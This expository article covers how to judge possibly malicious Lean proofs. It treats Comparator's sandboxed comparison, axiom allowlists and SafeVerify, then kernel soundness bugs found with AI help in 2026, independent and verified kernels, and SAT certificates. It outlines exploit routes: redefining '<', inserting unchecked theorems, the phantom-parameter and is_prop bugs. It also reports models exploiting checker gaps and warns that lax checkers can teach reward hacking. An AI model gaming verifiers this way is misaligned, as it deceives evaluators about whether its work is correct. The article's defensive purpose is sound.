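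The same audit found no dependence on `sorryAx` in the proofs of two other models, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B. A contest organiser could therefore test a judging system on several provers without noticing the gap, and then receive an entry from a prover that had learned to use it.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that Comparator does not address the `apply?` bug, because the bug operated below the level of tactics. This seems inconsistent with the audit. If the theorem depends on `sorryAx`, an axiom allowlist rejects it. If Lean never recorded the theorem, Comparator won't find it in the compiled entry and so can't accept it.

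### From editor marks to Comparator

The Lean Language Reference lists the available checks in order of strictness. The least strict is a pair of blue check marks that appears next to a theorem in the editor when the kernel has accepted a proof of it from whatever the file and its imports declare. This protects someone writing a proof against unfinished steps, a `sorry` in the theorem itself and faulty tactics. Relying on it means assuming that the imported libraries were written honestly, that nobody has declared a false axiom, and that the statement means what it appears to mean.

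The command `#print axioms large_lt` lists the axioms that the theorem and its lemmas use. It reveals hidden uses of `sorry`, custom axioms and native evaluation, so the judge no longer has to trust that the axioms are sound. But the judge still has to trust that the entry has not tampered with Lean, because an entry can change what Lean's commands do. Rute mentions a bug that made `#print axioms` report no axioms for a theorem that used some.

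lean4checker reads the compiled files and rechecks the stored declarations with the kernel. With `--fresh`, it also rechecks the imported libraries. This catches theorems that somebody added to the environment without a kernel check. But lean4checker assumes that the compiled files are well formed. It also has no challenge file to compare the entry with, so it accepts a valid proof of `37 < large` even if the entry has redefined `<`.

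Comparator also compares the entry with the organiser's challenge, and it builds the entry in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the entry's code can do to the machine. The Reference recommends it whenever a proof might be malicious. Applied to the impossible challenge, the four checks work out as follows:

| Entry | Mildest check that stops it |
|---|---|
| Leaves `sorry` as the proof | Editor marks |
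| Uses a lemma whose proof is `sorry` | `#print axioms` |
| Declares `37 < 5` as an axiom | `#print axioms` |
| Uses `native_decide` with misleading compiled code | `#print axioms` |
| Inserts the theorem without a kernel check | lean4checker |
| Changes `large` to 38 | Comparator |
| Redefines `<` | Comparator |
| Alters files on the judge's machine during the build | Comparator |

### How Comparator judges an entry

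Comparator's stand-alone version reads a short configuration file. For the impossible challenge, it could look like this:

```
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Entry",
  "theorem_names": ["large_lt"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["Classical.choice", "propext", "Quot.sound"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

The first two entries name the organiser's file and the contestant's file. The next two name the theorem to prove and the axioms the proof may use. The last entry determines whether a second kernel, nanoda, also checks the proof. *FormalQualBench*'s configuration for the de Bruijn–Erdős theorem permits the same three axioms but leaves nanoda off. If a challenge asks entrants to supply a definition, such as the number `large` in the original example, the organiser lists the definition's name under `definition_names`.

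According to the documentation from Lean, Comparator then works through these steps:

1. It builds the challenge in a sandbox. The build can read the whole file system but can write only to the system folder `/dev` and the project's build folder, `.lake`.
2. A separate program, lean4export, converts the compiled challenge to text. It runs in a sandbox that doesn't allow it to write to the build folder.
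3. Comparator builds and exports the entry in the same way.
4. It compares the theorem's statement in the two exports, together with every definition on which the statement depends. It also compares the basic declarations that the kernel treats specially, even if the theorem doesn't mention them.
5. It checks that the entry's proof uses only permitted axioms.
6. It passes the entry's declarations through the kernel.

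An entry that redefines `<` fails at step 4. The two theorems look identical in the source code, but in the exported text the organiser's version refers to Lean's standard instance for `<` and the entrant's refers to another one.

The comparison is syntactic, so the two versions must have the same form, not just the same meaning. If the challenge says `37 < large`, an entrant who writes `large > 37` fails, even though Lean defines the second as the first. Honest entrants therefore have to copy the statement from the challenge, a minor inconvenience that keeps the comparison simple. When Comparator's developer, Henrik Böving, described the design in October 2025, the code that compared the files, checked the axioms and ran the kernel was only 176 lines long.

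Most of the remaining work protects the judge from the entry. Lean stores compiled files as images of the computer's memory, and a program that loads such a file follows the memory pointers in it without checking them. Comparator parses the exported text instead of loading the entrant's file into its own process. In January 2026, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presented a malformed entry that got past lean4checker and another judge, SafeVerify, but not Comparator, because the conversion to text removed the malformed part.

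### What the organiser still has to ensure

Comparator trusts the challenge file. If the challenge omits the word "prime" by mistake, Comparator will check every entry against the wrong statement. It also trusts the challenge's imports and the project's build settings, so entrants must not supply any of these. FormalQualBench's instructions tell the user to copy the original problem into `Challenge.lean`. In a contest, the organiser should do this from a clean copy and ignore any challenge file submitted with an entry.

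The organiser must not compile an entry on the judging machine before Comparator runs, and must not run Comparator with administrator rights. The sandbox must also be secure. The current one, landrun, has a known vulnerability, and the documentation gives an extra command to work around it until Linux 7.1 fixes it.

Böving says the sandbox blocks network access, but an entry's code can still read any file open to the judge's account while the entry builds. If the organiser's reference proof or a rival's entry is on the same machine, an entry could copy it, and Comparator would correctly report a valid proof. When money is at stake, the judging machine should contain only the challenge and the entry being judged.

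If a challenge leaves a definition for the entrant to fill in, a person or another program also needs to review the entry, because Comparator can't check whether the definition answers the question. In the earlier Riemann hypothesis example, it would accept the hypothesis itself as the "answer".

That leaves Lean's logic, Comparator's own code and the kernels. The release notes in The Lean Language Reference mention kernel bugs that survived the export to text and so also affected checks with Comparator. Recent versions of Lean include the command `lake comparator`, whose `--paranoid` option runs several independently written kernels. The Reference recommends this option for every potentially malicious entry. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, also plans a `lake check` command that exports and rechecks a project, so that ordinary users do this routinely.

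### SafeVerify and faster checks

*SafeVerify* is an older judge that also compares an entry with a target file. PutnamBench's official leaderboard has used it for some submissions, and so has TheoremMarketplace, a website for theorem bounties. SafeVerify replays both files through the kernel, compares their declarations and permits only the three standard axioms. But it doesn't provide a sandbox or replay imports. It also doesn't check for `implemented_by`, which matters in contests about programs that somebody will run. SafeVerify's developer published a fix within six hours of Hanson's discovery.

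SafeVerify is looser than Comparator about unfinished definitions. It lets the entrant replace the body of any definition in the target file that depends on `sorry`. Suppose the organiser leaves `large` as `sorry`, defines `gap` as `large - 37`, and asks for a proof that `gap` is positive. SafeVerify would let the entrant redefine `gap` as 1, because `gap` depends on `large`. Comparator would reject this entry because it allows changes only to the definitions the organiser has named.

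Comparator's main disadvantage is its speed. Xin and colleagues ran three tools on 1,000 requests that users had sent to AXLE, with a limit of ten minutes per request:

| Tool | Median time | Requests with a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AXLE's `verify_proof` | 0.97 s | 100% |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 s | 99.9% |
| Comparator | 95.7 s | 93.8% |

AXLE is so much faster mainly because it doesn't repeat the kernel check. It compares the statement and the axioms but doesn't check that everything in the environment got there in the normal way, so it can wrongly accept a theorem that was inserted some other way. Xin and colleagues acknowledge this and say such entries are rare in practice. AXLE and Comparator agreed on all 938 requests for which Comparator returned a verdict.

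Comparator and AXLE agreed on all 938 proofs, rejecting 880 and accepting 58. But the requests came from ordinary users, who had little reason to attack the service, so the agreement is little evidence of how AXLE handles entries written to fool it. The 58 accepted proofs are also too few to rule out Comparator rejecting about 5% of what AXLE accepts. SafeVerify rejected seven proofs that both other tools accepted, because Lean includes the file name in the internal names of private lemmas, and SafeVerify treated the renamed lemmas as missing.

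A contest with a few hundred entries can take a minute and a half to check each one. That is harder when training a model on thousands of attempts per step, because expensive processors sit idle while the checker runs. However, Rute warns that training with a lax checker can teach a model to exploit the gaps without anybody noticing. For example, if a proof passes the tactics but fails in the kernel, the model could learn to switch off the kernel. Rute would accept a faster, less secure check for training but wants the slow one for final benchmark results and anything that involves money. A developer could then run both checks on a sample of the rewarded proofs to see whether the model had started to rely on the difference between them.

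### The layout of lean-eval

On Lean's own leaderboard, lean-eval, anyone can propose a problem, but people review it before it enters a release of the benchmark. According to Lean, Comparator then checks the solutions automatically, and an entry needs only to be correct and pass. The number of solutions makes automatic checking necessary. In June 2026 the leading system, ByteDance's Seed Prover, had solved 45 problems, and by September Lean listed Axiom Prover first with 264.

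For each solved problem, the leaderboard shows the organiser's formal statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof, next to a note on how the entrant produced the solution and, if available, a link to the proof. Visitors can therefore check what a system has proved without reading its code, though they may have to look up some definitions. The statement of the Rokhlin lemma, a result about dynamical systems, uses three terms that the benchmark defines itself, and a mistake in any of them would affect every solution.

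### Proofs that arrive without a challenge

Sometimes nobody has written a challenge before the proof appears. In November 2026 Alpöge released a 175,187-file Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. For such cases, Rute had suggested stating the theorem independently and then using the released proof to prove that statement.

Schiller (2026) did this as part of an audit in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* After building the archive, which took 52 hours, Schiller wrote out the hypothesis in full, using Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, and proved it in one step from Alpöge's theorem. Lean accepted the proof and reported exactly the three standard axioms.

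Schiller also searched the files for 16 suspicious words. The search found no `sorry`, `axiom` or `native_decide`, but it did find two calls to a function that adds declarations, four definitions of new commands or tactics, and five blocks of code that run during the build. Schiller read them all and found nothing that avoided the kernel. A word search like this can help by directing a human reader to a few lines among many thousands of files, but Schiller stresses that it can't rule out tricks that use other words. The audit didn't include a replay, but Lean's developers and others have reported checking the exported proof with several kernels.

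Schiller wrote the audit in response to a critique by Nielsen, who had noticed that a condition in the proof meant to express a geometric property was defined as `True`, so every object satisfies it. Nielsen concluded that the archive proved only a tautology. Schiller confirmed that the final theorem depends on this definition but rejected Nielsen's conclusion.

The audit illustrates why with an example certificate for the number 5 that contains two facts, `True` and 5 = 2 + 3. Anyone can derive 5 = 2 + 3 from the certificate, and the uninformative `True` does no harm. In Alpöge's proof, Schiller traced the proof of the trivial condition from one object to the next and found no step that extracts information from it.

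Nielsen's objection would have been serious if the trivial condition had been part of the statement. A theorem that every object with a certain geometric property is finite means something different if the property is defined so that every object has it. Within a proof, a badly named or pointless definition may mislead readers about how the argument works, but the kernel has still checked that the conclusion follows. Comparator therefore compares the definitions the statement depends on and lets entrants define whatever else they like in the proof.

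## Bugs in proof kernels and the use of several checkers

Comparator's last step is to pass an entry to a kernel. A bug in the kernel can make it accept a false theorem even if the statement matches the challenge and the proof uses only the three standard axioms. Such bugs were rare for years, but between 22 July and 21 August 2026, people working with AI models found so many in Lean that its developers published three patch releases.

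### From one missing check to every theorem

Lean's logic treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. For example, one proof that a natural number exists might use 0 and another might use 1. Treating these proofs as equal is safe as long as no operation can extract the number from a proof. Such an operation would return 0 for one proof and 1 for the other, and since equal inputs must give equal outputs, 0 would equal 1.

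When an expression extracts a component from a larger object, the kernel therefore checks whether that object is a proof. The function behind this check, `is_prop`, had a bug until August 2026. Lean's release notes for version 4.34 (2026) explain that if the function couldn't simplify an expression far enough to decide, it returned "no" when it should have rejected the expression. OpenAI's internal models exploited this bug to derive `False`, the proposition that has no proof.

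Everything follows from `False`. If an entrant has such a proof and calls it `bad`, the impossible challenge from the last section takes one more line:

```
theorem large_lt : 37 < large := False.elim bad
```

The same `bad` would also prove the Riemann hypothesis and its negation. A kernel bug can therefore invalidate the whole contest, whereas a wrong formal statement invalidates only one problem.

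The `is_prop` bug was an error in the kernel's code. Lean's logic forbids extracting the number, but the kernel failed to enforce that rule. A flaw in the logic itself would be worse, because every correctly written kernel would accept the false proof, so running several would not help.

There is good evidence that Lean's logic is sound. Werner and Carneiro showed that it is consistent if and only if a slightly extended version of ZFC, the standard set theory of mathematics, is consistent. The extension adds infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) went further and showed that Lean and the extended set theory prove exactly the same formulas of second-order arithmetic, which covers statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers.

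The Collatz conjecture is a formula of this kind. If the "disproof" of July 2026 had followed Lean's rules, the extended set theory would also refute the conjecture. So when a kernel accepts something absurd, it is reasonable to suspect the program first.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Ramana Kumar's AI-assisted repository of 25 July 2026 contained a "proof" that the conjecture is false, with no `sorry`. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

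The official kernel's bug was in its handling of nested inductive types. An inductive type is a type defined by listing the ways to build its values, and a nested one appears inside another type in its own definition. Here is a harmless example:

```
inductive Tagged (tag : Nat) (α : Type) where
  | mk : α → Tagged tag α

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Tagged 7 Tree → Tree
```

A `Tree` is either a leaf or a node that contains another tree with the tag 7. To process this definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type to replace `Tagged 7 Tree`. But `mk` stores only a value of type α and not the tag, so the 7 does not appear in the auxiliary type. De Moura calls such a parameter a phantom. The kernel checked only the auxiliary type, so it never checked the 7. An attacker could replace the 7 with an expression that violates Lean's typing rules to get a proof of `False`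 accepted.

Lean's front end, which translates source code for the kernel, does check this position, so the exploit had to use metaprogramming to send the definition directly to the kernel.

Nanoda checked the position too, but older versions had an unrelated bug. A projection, the operation that extracts a component from an object, names the object's type, and those versions did not verify that name. Kumar's proof was built so that the old nanoda accepted the expression that the official kernel skipped, and the same file therefore got past both kernels.

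Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had been available for about a week. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a small proof of `False` and reported the kernel bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour later and released it in version 4.32.2 the same day. Lean's release notes for that version (2026) warn that the kernel bug was exploitable even with Comparator and urge anyone who has to judge malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

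Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that both bugs surfaced in the same month because models had become strong enough to find them. A security advisory from Openwall (2026) quotes de Moura as saying that "this is going to keep happening."

VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as affected. Its description also places the projection fault in Lean's kernel. De Moura's account places the fault in nanoda, is more detailed, and fits the advice to update nanoda.

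The exploit required metaprogramming, so some people proposed restricting metaprogramming. De Moura calls this misguided. An attacker can also write compiled files directly or modify memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself, in its own process. A contest organiser has even less reason to rely on such a restriction, because the entrant controls everything that happens before the export.

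### What other searches found

Lean's kernel had an arithmetic bug in 2022, before the Collatz bug. In March 2026 Stérin used Claude to search proof assistants for proofs of `False` and found seven in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. The comparison was uneven because experts did not give the two searches equal hints. Finding none in Lean also meant little, because later searches there soon succeeded.

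Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find the first of the summer's bugs. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026, exploiting it required malicious code in the same process as the kernel. Such code can get a bad proof accepted in more direct ways. Comparator was not vulnerable to the bug.

After the Collatz report, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. Lean's release notes for version 4.33 (2026) list twelve changes to the kernel, including the fixes for Hulin's and Kumar's bugs. Five fix soundness bugs, and a sixth fixes a possible one. The other six harden the kernel or make corrections that don't affect soundness. Only two of the five soundness bugs affected users of Comparator.

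In August, Selsam reported three more ways to prove `False`. One was the `is_prop` bug. Another came from how the kernel reused earlier comparisons. The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test never accepts unequal expressions, but it sometimes rejects equal ones. To save time, the kernel also combined earlier results, so if it had found that a equals b and b equals c, it took a to equal c, even when the direct test would have rejected that pair. The result of a comparison therefore depended on which comparisons the kernel had already made.

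A crafted file exploited this while the kernel was generating a recursor, the function that carries out induction on an inductive type. The recursor's type and one of its computation rules disagreed, which was enough to derive `False`. The repaired kernel stores only the exact pairs it has compared. It also checks each generated recursor's type and whether its computation rules match that type.

The third route used a bug in Lean's runtime, not in the kernel's logic. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory so that it can free the object when none remain. An attacker could make this 32-bit counter overflow. According to Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026, on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, the overflow could make the kernel use memory that it had already freed, and an attacker could extend the error into a proof of `False`.

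The same release replaced an old version of GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic with large numbers, because versions before 6.3.0 could give wrong results in rare cases. It also limited the numbers that the kernel will compute to 128 MB each by default.

In September, Trail of Bits reported a fault that looks similar but needs a different defence. It concerned a low-level function that extracts part of a string. When that part starts at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) explains that a proof can use both results to conclude that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and then derive Fermat's Last Theorem.

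The editor showed blue check marks for this "proof", although the kernel had worked correctly. The proof relied on `native_decide`, so an axiom allowlist would have rejected it. Running more kernels would not have helped, because each could correctly accept whatever follows from the axiom that `native_decide` adds.

### Do independent kernels catch each other's bugs?

According to Lean's slides of June 2026, disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs "that neither would catch alone". De Moura maintained this after the Collatz affair, pointing out that the false proof had needed two different bugs in two programs. Paulson drew the opposite lesson, writing on 30 July that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. He compared stored proofs to a spare car that you tow everywhere but that won't start when the first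 one breaks down.

The summer's record gives both of them something:

| Bug | Did nanoda catch it? | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (Collatz) | Yes, but an old version accepted Kumar's file because of its own bug | lean4lean had the same bug |
| Kernel mistakes that OpenAI had found by 1 August | Yes, all of them | – |
| Remembered comparisons | Yes, both known exploits | lean-inductive-models also caught both |
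| `is_prop` | No | lean4lean probably does not have the bug |
| Overflowing reference counter | Yes, it does not use Lean's runtime | Other kernels outside Lean's runtime were safe too |

Paulson's claim was out of date within days, at least if "detecting" an error means rejecting a false proof that the official kernel accepts. It is still true in the narrower sense that none of these cases began with a routine second check rejecting a proof people believed. Somebody seems to have found the bug first and then tried the exploit on nanoda. But an organiser mainly needs the second kernel to reject the entry, and nanoda would usually have done that.

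The table also supports de Moura's own condition that both kernels must be up to date. The version of nanoda that accepted the Collatz file was about a week old.

A second kernel also helps more when it is more independent of the first. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean is written in Lean, but Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean* describes it as derived directly from the official C++ kernel and "not really an independent implementation". It had the Collatz bug because Carneiro had ported that part of the code. Even so, the project keeps a list of the kernel bugs it has uncovered. Writing a second version can therefore expose bugs in the first, even if running both gives limited protection.

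Paulson also argues that Lean's kernel is too big. Proof assistants in the HOL family, such as HOL Light and HOL4, start from a little logic and a simple theory of functions. Their developers construct inductive types from these, which Paulson calls "honest toil". They turn a type's definition into an operation on sets that can only add elements, and take the smallest set that the operation leaves unchanged. Since this happens outside the kernel, a mistake in it cannot lead to a contradiction. Lean's kernel has inductive types built in, so it has to process them correctly.

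The bugs fit this diagnosis fairly well. Two of the five soundness bugs fixed in version 4.33 were in the handling of nested inductive types, and the August exploit that used remembered comparisons attacked a recursor. Paulson says pattern matching with recursive functions in the kernel also caused several of Rocq's soundness bugs. But a smaller logic would not have prevented the counter overflow or the faults in GMP.

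Paulson's preferred design doesn't guarantee safety either. He acknowledges that a few soundness bugs have been found in Isabelle, more than in HOL Light or HOL4. For anyone who cares most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. That is good advice for an organiser who is free to choose the proof system, but a contest whose statements use Lean's library would first have to translate all the definitions.

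Breitner has since built lean-inductive-models, the tool in the table, which constructs any inductive type from five basic ones and generates ordinary Lean proofs that the resulting rules hold. A checker named ind-models, apparently based on this tool, needs 36 minutes of computing time for Lean's mathematics library. The official kernel needs about 34, so the extra safety adds little computing time.

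### Why the failure rates do not multiply

Suppose two kernels each accept one in a thousand invalid proofs. If their failures are independent, only one invalid proof in a million will get past both. This estimate is reasonable for honest mistakes, which people don't choose for their effect on the kernels.

A dishonest entrant does choose. The kernels are public, so the entrant can test as many files as they like at home and submit only one that passes both. With a million independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is

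1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

With five million attempts it is over 99%. The organiser never sees the failed attempts, and the file that arrives is certain to pass.

It makes more sense to estimate the chance that somebody can find a file that both kernels wrongly accept. Suppose that, on the day of judging, the official kernel has a 30% chance of containing a bug the entrant can find, and nanoda has a 20% chance. If these are independent, the chance that both contain one is 6%. The chance of finding a file that both wrongly accept is then at most 6%, because two unrelated bugs cannot always be combined in one file as they were in the Collatz proof.

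Bugs in the official kernel and nanoda are not independent, because both implement the same complicated logic. Both got `is_prop` wrong, for example. If nanoda is vulnerable in half of the cases where the official kernel is, the chance that both are vulnerable is 15%. For a direct port such as lean4lean, it might be close to 30%. With these made-up figures, adding nanoda reduces the risk by a factor of two to five, which is well worth having but far less than a factor of a thousand.

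The calculation also shows why it is risky to judge protection by the number of checkers, since five kernels that share an ancestor may protect an organiser less than two unrelated ones.

### Con-leche and con-ron

A verified kernel comes with a proof that its checking algorithm cannot accept a contradiction. Carneiro has been working towards this with lean4lean for years. When the Collatz bug appeared, his proof did not yet cover inductive types, where the bug was. De Moura thinks finishing that part would have exposed the bug.

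Rather than wait, Breitner asked Claude on 30 July to build a fork of nanoda that would justify each of its steps in a small proof system for set theory. For example, whenever the checker simplified an expression, it would also prove that the old and new expressions stood for the same set. The checker would not need to be correct in general, because every proof it accepted would come with its own justification. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Lean's mathematics library, but it was too slow, and Breitner gave it up. One by-product was lean-inductive-models.

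The other approach is to prove a checker correct once, as was done for con-leche. Claude wrote the program and the proof in Lean, under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, each proposition stands for a set, and each proof of it stands for an element of that set. `False` stands for the empty set, which has no elements, so the theorem implies that con-leche never accepts a proof of `False`.

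The theorem assumes that the set theory is consistent, which few mathematicians doubt. Its proof also has to be correct, and the kernel that checks it is the official one, the same program people were worried about. But they were mainly worried about proofs designed to exploit a bug, and Breitner and Claude were not trying to write one. Other kernels can also check the proof.

More seriously, the theorem is about con-leche's source code, but a judge runs a compiled program, so a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make con-leche give a wrong answer. The overflowing reference counter and the memory error that an AI agent found in April while attacking lean-zip were both bugs of this kind.

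This is why Breitner also used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and then used a tool named Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. De Moura argues that the same compiler or runtime bug is very unlikely to occur in both Lean and Rust, so a proof that passes both programs is well protected. Independence is more plausible here than for the official kernel and nanoda. The two programs share an algorithm, which would normally be a weakness, but the algorithm is the part with a proof.

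Although con-leche is verified, it executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking Lean's mathematics library, and it finishes in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

Lean ships with four additional kernels: con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs all four on a project, along with a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory instead of continuing with a possibly wrong answer.

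### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The new kernels had their first big test on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It has 17 million lines of code. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded what each checker did on the first day:

| Checker | Result by 22:05 UTC |
|---|---|
| con-leche, latest version | Accepted the whole export in 3 min 15 s, on 64 threads |
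| nanoda | Accepted the whole export in 27 min 42 s, on 80 threads |
| lean4lean | Accepted all 175,187 compiled files, five of them only with a higher step limit |
| Official kernel, file by file | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| Official kernel, on the whole export | Still running |
| con-leche and con-ron as shipped with Lean 4.36 | Declined |

In the two declined runs, the shipped versions of con-leche and con-ron stopped without a verdict because they did not support a kind of inductive type used in the proof. The latest version of con-leche did support it. Con-leche's theorem guarantees that it accepts nothing contradictory, but not that it accepts every valid proof. An organiser who requires every kernel to accept a winning entry might therefore reject a valid one, and needs a rule for entries that a kernel declines.

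A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared the proof correct. By then the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers had accepted the export. The communities applied four criteria that the Xena Project had published the week before: the formal statement must be right, the code must compile, the code must prove that statement, and the proof must be valid.

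Only the last of these concerns kernels. For the third, the communities wrote the statement of the hypothesis in a separate file and compared it with Alpöge's theorem using both Comparator and a new comparison mode in con-leche. Software that compares statements may also have bugs, so a second program is helpful.

These checks are about the best evidence an organiser can get about a proof. The kernels come from at least two separate lines of development, two of them come with proofs of their own, and all of them checked an export that could not run any code from the original files.

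### The Kernel Arena and the limits of size

Lean's developers run a public test of kernels, the Lean Kernel Arena. In late November 2026 it compared 36 checkers, written in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and TeX. Each checker gets 97 invalid proofs to reject and 150 valid ones to accept, plus 30 corner cases where either answer is acceptable.

Lean ranks the checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid proofs they reject, and only then by speed. A checker may decline a test without losing points for correctness, which is sensible because declining is not dangerous. A selection of the results:

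| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs accepted | Tests declined, valid and invalid | Time for Lean's mathematics library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 0 | 0 | 1.1 min |
| con-ron | Rust | 0 | 9 | 9.6 min |
| nanoda | Rust | 0 | 2 | 16.0 min |
| con-leche | Lean | 0 | 9 | 17.0 min |
| Official kernel 4.35 | C++ | 0 | 0 | 33.7 min |
| rpylean | Python | 4 | 2 | 1.6 min |

The times are computed from the number of instructions, so they don't reflect any gain from running on several threads. The official kernel is one of the slower programs in the table. Speed doesn't indicate safety, though. The checker rpylean is about twenty times as fast as the official kernel but accepts four invalid proofs. Nine of the 36 checkers accept at least one invalid proof.

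The Arena's tests include the exploits from the summer of 2026. One of them, `nested-unused-param`, appears from its name to be the Collatz bug, and only a checker named metalean-fast still accepts it. Public tests like these are good at keeping known bugs from coming back, but they can't rule out unknown ones. Before the summer, the official kernel would have passed any test suite that did not yet contain these exploits. A perfect score is also weaker evidence for a new checker than for an old one, since the new checker's author could consult the tests while writing it.

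The 36 checkers are also far from independent. Con-ron is a translation of con-leche, several entries are the same program compiled for a different platform, and lean4lean is a port of the official kernel. An organiser who wants a second or third checker should look at where its code comes from before its score.

Size is becoming a more immediate problem than correctness. The largest test in the Arena, the export of Lean's mathematics library, is 5.9 GB. The export of the Riemann proof is 61.6 GB, and Sutherland recommends about 100 GB of memory for repeating the full check. Con-leche alone needs about 50 GB.

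De Moura mentions a Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. If exports grow in proportion to the code, a billion lines would take between two and four terabytes. De Moura writes that the current approach to external checking does not scale to projects of that size. Lean's developers are working on a more compact export format and on incremental checking, in which an external kernel would recheck only what has changed.

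Until then, an organiser has to limit the size of entries to what the judging machines can handle. Otherwise, an entrant could submit a proof that only the official kernel can finish checking in time, and the entry that most needs a second check would not get one. The limit should apply to the exported proof as well as the source code, because a few lines of Lean can generate a very large proof.

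## Wrong answers from SAT and SMT solvers

Lean stores its proofs, so an organiser can check each one with several kernels. Dafny and Verus normally keep only the result from their solver, Z3. If Z3 wrongly returns "unsatisfiable", a wrong program can pass even though the specification is right and the entrant has added no assumptions.

### A refutation in two steps

A SAT solver works with variables that are either true or false. Its input is a list of clauses, and at least one part of each clause has to hold. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example with four clauses, where ¬x means that x is false:

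1. x or y
2. x or ¬y
3. ¬x or y
4. ¬x or ¬y

Without clause 4, a solver could answer "satisfiable" and return the solution x = true, y = true. Anyone can check these values against the first three clauses, regardless of how the solver found them. Adding clause 4 leaves no solution. A judge can confirm this by trying all four combinations of values, but a formula with 100 variables has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, which is too many to try, and the answer "unsatisfiable" alone gives the judge nothing else to check.

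The Pseudo-Boolean Competition is a contest for solvers that handle inequalities over true/false variables. Its *PB'26 competition WBO* warns that an "unsatisfiable" answer "is not reliable". A program tests every solution that a solver returns, but the only check on an "unsatisfiable" answer is whether another solver found a solution.

A certificate gives the judge something to check. In LRAT, a common certificate format, x becomes 1, y becomes 2, and a minus sign means "not". The certificate for the four clauses has two lines:

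```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

Each line contains the step number, the parts of a new clause, a 0, the hints and a second 0, in that order. The hints are the numbers of the earlier clauses that justify the new one. Step 5 adds the clause "x" and justifies it with clauses 1 and 2. Step 6 adds a clause with no parts, which nothing can satisfy, and justifies it with clauses 5, 3 and 4.

To check step 5, the checker assumes the opposite of the new clause, that x is false. Clause 1 then requires y to be true, which makes both parts of clause 2 false. This is a contradiction, so x must be true and the checker adds clause 5. Step 6 needs no assumption. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then makes y true, and both parts of clause 4 are false. The four original clauses therefore contradict each other.

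For each hint, the checker crosses out the parts of the clause already known to be false. If one part remains, it must be true, and if none remains, the checker has found a contradiction. If the hints run out before it finds one, it rejects the step.

The older DRAT format lists the new clauses without hints, so the checker has to search for the clauses it needs, possibly among millions. A program that does this quickly is complicated. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016), which introduced LRAT, therefore splits the work between a fast, unverified program that adds the hints and a small, verified checker that goes through the result. Nobody has to trust the first program, since the checker rejects bad hints. The first program may even turn an incorrect proof into a correct one, which is harmless because the corrected proof shows that the formula is unsatisfiable.

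Philipp's Isabelle specification of LRAT checking is only 26 lines long. Some solvers can also write the hints themselves. For a geometry proof, *Happy Ending* (2024) sent the output of the solver CaDiCaL directly to a verified checker while the solver was running. This took little extra time and avoided storing large files.

### Which contests ask for certificates

The SAT Competition's *Output Format* requires all entrants in the Main track to write a proof whenever they answer "unsatisfiable". *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that entrants in the previous contest chose one of three verified checkers, and that a formula counted as unsolved if the checker ran out of time. Solvers had 5,000 seconds per formula, and the checking tools had 45,000. In practice, checking takes about as long as solving, though LRAT checking is much faster.

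The slides of the Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) make it possible to see how much a certificate requirement changes a ranking. Solvers in its certified tracks write proofs of up to 100 GB, and a verified checker has five hours for each. These are the top four in the track for optimisation problems, where a solver has to show that no better solution exists:

| Solver | Solved, all answers | Solved, certified answers only |
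|---|---|---|
| roundingsat-satsuma-opt | 319 (1st) | 308 (2nd) |
| roundingsat-opt | 318 (2nd) | 317 (1st) |
| Exact | 297 (3rd) | 262 (4th) |
| roundingsat-ihs | 283 (4th) | 281 (3rd) |

Requiring proofs changed the winner. Local-PB won the main ranking with 369 problems solved but did not take part in the certified track, so an organiser who insists on certificates may exclude the strongest entrant. The requirement had little effect on the two leaders of the certified track, which each solved only three more of the 585 problems when they did not have to write proofs.

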